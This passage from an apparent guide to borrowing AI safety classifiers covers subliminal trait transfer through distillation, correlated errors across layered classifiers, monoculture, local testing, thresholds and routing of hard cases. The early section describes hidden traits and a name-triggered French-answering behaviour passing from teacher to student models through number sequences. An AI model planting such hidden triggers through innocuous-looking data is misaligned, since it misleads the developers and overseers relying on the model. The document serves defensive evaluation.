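In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest, and the student began to name owls as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

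Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with identical weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs on any topic moves the student's weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's moved, so the student also acquires some of the teacher's other changes.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. The effect also depended on context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. A model without that training mentioned them in 9%.

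In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different bases, though it was usually far weaker. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison student, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a typical gain of under one point. These students learned from text that the teacher wrote. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage.

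More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then used number sequences from the teacher to train a student with the same base model. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the prompts with men's names.

None of these experiments involved safety classifiers, so they are an analogy, and probably a loose one for most of the copies described earlier. HarmAug's student, for instance, had a different base from its teacher, Llama Guard 3, and a one-word verdict carries much less information than a page of numbers. Qwen3Guard is closer to the risky arrangement because it is a Qwen model that learned from other Qwen models' labels. Reading the training examples can't rule out an inherited bias, so a borrower has to test the student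 itself. The borrower can also lower the risk by choosing a student with a different base from its teacher's.

### Why shared errors weaken layered checks

Many services use two classifiers so that the second can catch what the first misses. Suppose that the first misses a share m₁ of harmful messages and the second a share m₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both classifiers miss exactly the same messages. The share that both miss is

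m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is the result for independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap. The table applies the formula to two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful messages, using the platform from the earlier example, which has 5,000 harmful messages a day.

| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Missed per day | Share of the first classifier's misses that the second catches |
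|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50 | 90% |
| 0.24 | 3.2% | 158 | 68% |
| 0.38 | 4.4% | 221 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 320 | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 500 | 0% |

A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 50 missed messages a day. At a correlation of 0.6, the real number would be more than six times as high, even though each classifier has 90% recall when tested alone.

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers. It found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. Models with different family names didn't reliably make more independent errors. The values for two safety classifiers could be higher or lower, and some correlation is unavoidable because an ambiguous message is hard for any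 classifier.

Research on general language models suggests that their errors are rarely independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. A borrower who combines the two best classifiers available may therefore get less extra protection than expected.

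*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. When a large Qwen model checked other models' answers, it marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on questions with known answers (51% against 41%). A checker with the same gaps as the model it checks will miss some of that model's mistakes.

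Both 2025 studies are analogies, because they tested exam questions and not moderation. Their measures also need adjusting for safety classifiers. When there are only two possible verdicts, two classifiers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same item. Goel and colleagues start from a measure that does this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

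Here c_obs is the share of items on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. If the accuracies are equal, k equals the correlation ρ. A developer who calculates k on harmful messages alone, where accuracy equals recall, can put the result directly into the formula for missed messages.

### When everyone uses the same classifier

If many platforms reuse one classifier, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they may all misjudge the same person. Suppose ten forums each wrongly flag 2% of harmless posts, and someone publishes the same harmless post on all ten. If the forums' classifiers err independently, the person has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag and almost no chance of ten. If the forums share one classifier and threshold, the chance of any wrong flag is only 2%, but a flag on one forum means a flag on all ten.

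The average number of wrong flags is the same in both cases (0.2 per post), but monoculture concentrates them on fewer people, who then have nowhere else to post. It is worst for people whose ordinary way of writing triggers the classifier, since the same error will recur with every post.

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. They had 20 firms rank the same applicants, each with a language model chosen at random, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of these rejections may be legitimate, because good judges would all rank an unsuitable applicant low. But the result shows that using different models doesn't remove the problem if the models make similar judgments.

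Some economists of hiring reply that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from. This argument doesn't carry over well to moderation, because posts don't compete for a limited number of places as job applicants do.

A small developer's own filter may be worse than a shared classifier. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a simple list of offensive words. In English, the list flagged 53% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 26% for the larger Qwen3Guard, and missed 61% of the hateful statements without slurs, compared with 9%. If ten forums replaced a shared classifier with ten lists of this quality, they would wrongly flag more people, and many of those people would be flagged on more than one forum, because such lists tend to contain the same words.

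The reply is convincing for a forum that would otherwise rely on a word list. It is weaker for a developer who can adapt a borrowed classifier, since different rules, thresholds and training examples would give users a real alternative to other forums. Monoculture does most harm when a flag leads to an automatic ban. If a person reviews each case and hears appeals, ten forums using the same classifier can still reach different decisions.

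### Testing on the borrower's own content

A classifier's score on public English benchmarks may be a poor guide to its performance on local text. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 77.5 on OpenAI's English moderation set but only 26.5 on Tan and colleagues' test of Singaporean text. Their own classifier, LionGuard 2, scored 70.5 on the English set and 77.0 on the Singaporean one. Tan and colleagues wrote the rules for the Singaporean test, which favours LionGuard 2, but a Singaporean platform with similar rules would still have picked the worse classifier for its needs if it had relied on the English results.

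The main difficulty is finding enough harmful examples. To estimate a recall of p within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

harmful messages. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is about 138. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a random sample has to contain some 27,700 messages to include that many. The false-positive rate is much easier to measure. About 3,000 harmless messages are enough to estimate a rate of 2% within half a point, and nearly all traffic is harmless.

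Messages that the classifier has already flagged can't be used to measure its recall, because they contain none of its misses and recall would appear to be 100%. User reports, or flags from a different classifier, give a less biased sample. A developer can also sample high-scoring messages more heavily than low-scoring ones, then weight each message by the inverse of its chance of selection. This needs fewer labels, but messages with a harm that the classifier can't recognise will score low, so the sample will contain few of them. Some of the labelling should therefore go to low-scoring messages that users reported.

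These numbers apply to each category and language separately. A test with 138 harmful messages might include five about self-harm, which is far too few. Comparing groups of users takes even more cases. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, at a typical error rate of 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a group whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 per group if the difference is 5 points.

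Small samples also produce apparent gaps between groups whose true error rates are the same. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the test has 100 cases for each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average by chance alone. Before concluding that the classifier treats the group with the worst result less well, a developer can shuffle the results among the groups many times and check whether the real gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

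Test cases are most useful in pairs that have similar wording but different meanings. A sexual-health forum could pair a frank question about consent with a message that pressures someone into sex. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers write or check the cases, since translated text differs from what people naturally write.

### Thresholds for each category and language

The same classifier score may mean different things in different categories or languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier whose typical score on harmless text that resembles hate speech was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, it would wrongly flag much more harmless text in Portuguese and miss more hate speech in French. Setting a separate threshold for each language would even out these errors. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers of moderation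 services to give more guidance on setting thresholds.

The best threshold for a category also depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged suicide threats lead to a helpline message and flagged insults lead to a suspension, a platform can accept more false flags for suicide threats than for insults.

However, separate thresholds can't fix a classifier that barely distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones, and the same toxicity classifier had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.64. Raising its threshold for one dialect would mean fewer wrong flags for that dialect's speakers but also less protection from abuse. If the AUROC for a group is near 0.5, the developer needs better training examples or a different classifier.

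### Examples labelled by the borrower's own reviewers

Local examples can help more than a large amount of public data. Tan and colleagues found that the same small classifier had an average F1 of 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets and 80.3 when trained only on local comments. Adding the public data to the local comments raised it only to 81.5. The final training set had 26,207 texts, and retraining takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

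The team had six people and six language models label a sample of the texts, then used the three models that agreed best with the people to label the rest. A small developer could copy this method, using its reviewers' time to choose and check the labelling models. It would have to be as careful about the providers' terms as with any other distillation, and the chosen models could still share an error that the sample didn't reveal.

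Even a few examples may correct a bias that comes from unbalanced data. In Kim, Choi and Kim's experiment, the false-positive gap between dialects and standard English fell from 11.5 points to about 0.1 when 1% of the training examples were in dialect. At 0.5%, the gap still averaged 5.2 points and varied greatly between training runs. The same language model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing, so correcting the bias on real posts would probably take more examples.

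The choice of examples matters as much as their number. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes an attempt to reduce false positives by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe and training on them. This halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier began treating whole topics as safe. The team then paired every safe example with a closely matched unsafe one, much like the pairs in HaloGuard 1.0, and had the same model write both so that the classifier couldn't tell them apart by style.

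The sexual-health forum could easily make the first mistake, because its reviewers will collect many frank questions that the classifier wrongly flagged. If the forum trained the classifier on those alone, it might also stop flagging descriptions of assault. The forum should add a violating post on a similar subject for each question, and keep its test messages out of the training set. Reviewers have biases too, so the forum could give them the context of each post, including its likely dialect, and have two people label the disputed ones.

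### Combining classifiers of different origin

A service with two classifiers can flag a message if either one flags it, which catches more harm, or only if both do, which reduces false flags. The table shows the results on the million-message platform for two classifiers that each have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. For simplicity, it uses the same correlation for misses and false flags.

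| Rule | Correlation | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | – | 500 | 19,900 |
| Either flags | 0 | 50 | 39,402 |
| Either flags | 0.6 | 320 | 27,701 |
| Both flag | 0 | 950 | 398 |
| Both flag | 0.6 | 680 | 12,099 |

A platform with few reviewers could benefit greatly from requiring both classifiers to flag an item if their errors were independent, since this would remove 98% of the false flags. At a correlation of 0.6, it would remove only 39%. The second classifier's value therefore depends as much on its independence as on its accuracy.

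Adding many more models to a vote doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested general models on legal questions, reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting didn't always select that answer. This is another analogy, but the same could happen on a platform that lets several related guards vote.

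A borrower should look for a second classifier with a different base model, different training data and a different source of labels. Llama Guard and a student model trained on its verdicts would be a poor pair. Documentation gives only a first indication of whether two classifiers make different errors, so the borrower should run both on its own labelled messages and calculate the correlation between their errors. With 138 harmful messages and 90% recall, each classifier would miss only about 14, which is enough to notice a large overlap in the misses but not to measure it precisely.

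### Sending hard cases to a larger model or a person

A borrower can copy the arrangement that Google tested with its Gemini probes, in which a small classifier passes uncertain cases to a larger model. Ponak and colleagues' guide, published with Musubi, covers when to do this and how to set the thresholds, and notes that a single model is sometimes better. The method works well for errors that the small classifier makes with low confidence.

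However, classifiers are often confident in their inherited errors. In one of Kim, Choi and Kim's examples, NSFW-T gave a harmless description of a bedroom a score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. A system that sent only text scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 for a further check would have blocked the second version without one.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) offers a way to find some of these cases by using a separate model to predict whether a guard's verdict is wrong. It was tested on datasets not used in its training. The best version, a language model that sees examples of the guard's past verdicts in its prompt, improved accuracy for all three guards tested. The gains were smaller for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss, which made fewer errors to begin with. One cheaper version, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, made results worse for those two guards. A borrower should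 therefore check that such a system is more accurate than the guard alone before paying for it.

The larger model should also have a different origin from the small one where possible. If the larger model labelled the small model's training data, the two will usually give the same verdict, even when it is wrong. A person who knows the community is a more independent check, but reviewers can read only a tiny share of the traffic, so the platform has to choose their cases carefully.

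Reviewers also need to see what the classifier missed, but random checks find few misses. On the million-message platform, 500 of the 975,600 messages that pass each day are harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random each day would find a harmful one about every two days. Misses are much more common among the messages that the first classifier passes and a second one flags. At a correlation of 0.24, these messages include 68% of the first classifier's misses. A platform could have reviewers read a random sample of them each week, then add the confirmed misses to its training examples, each paired with a similar harmless message.
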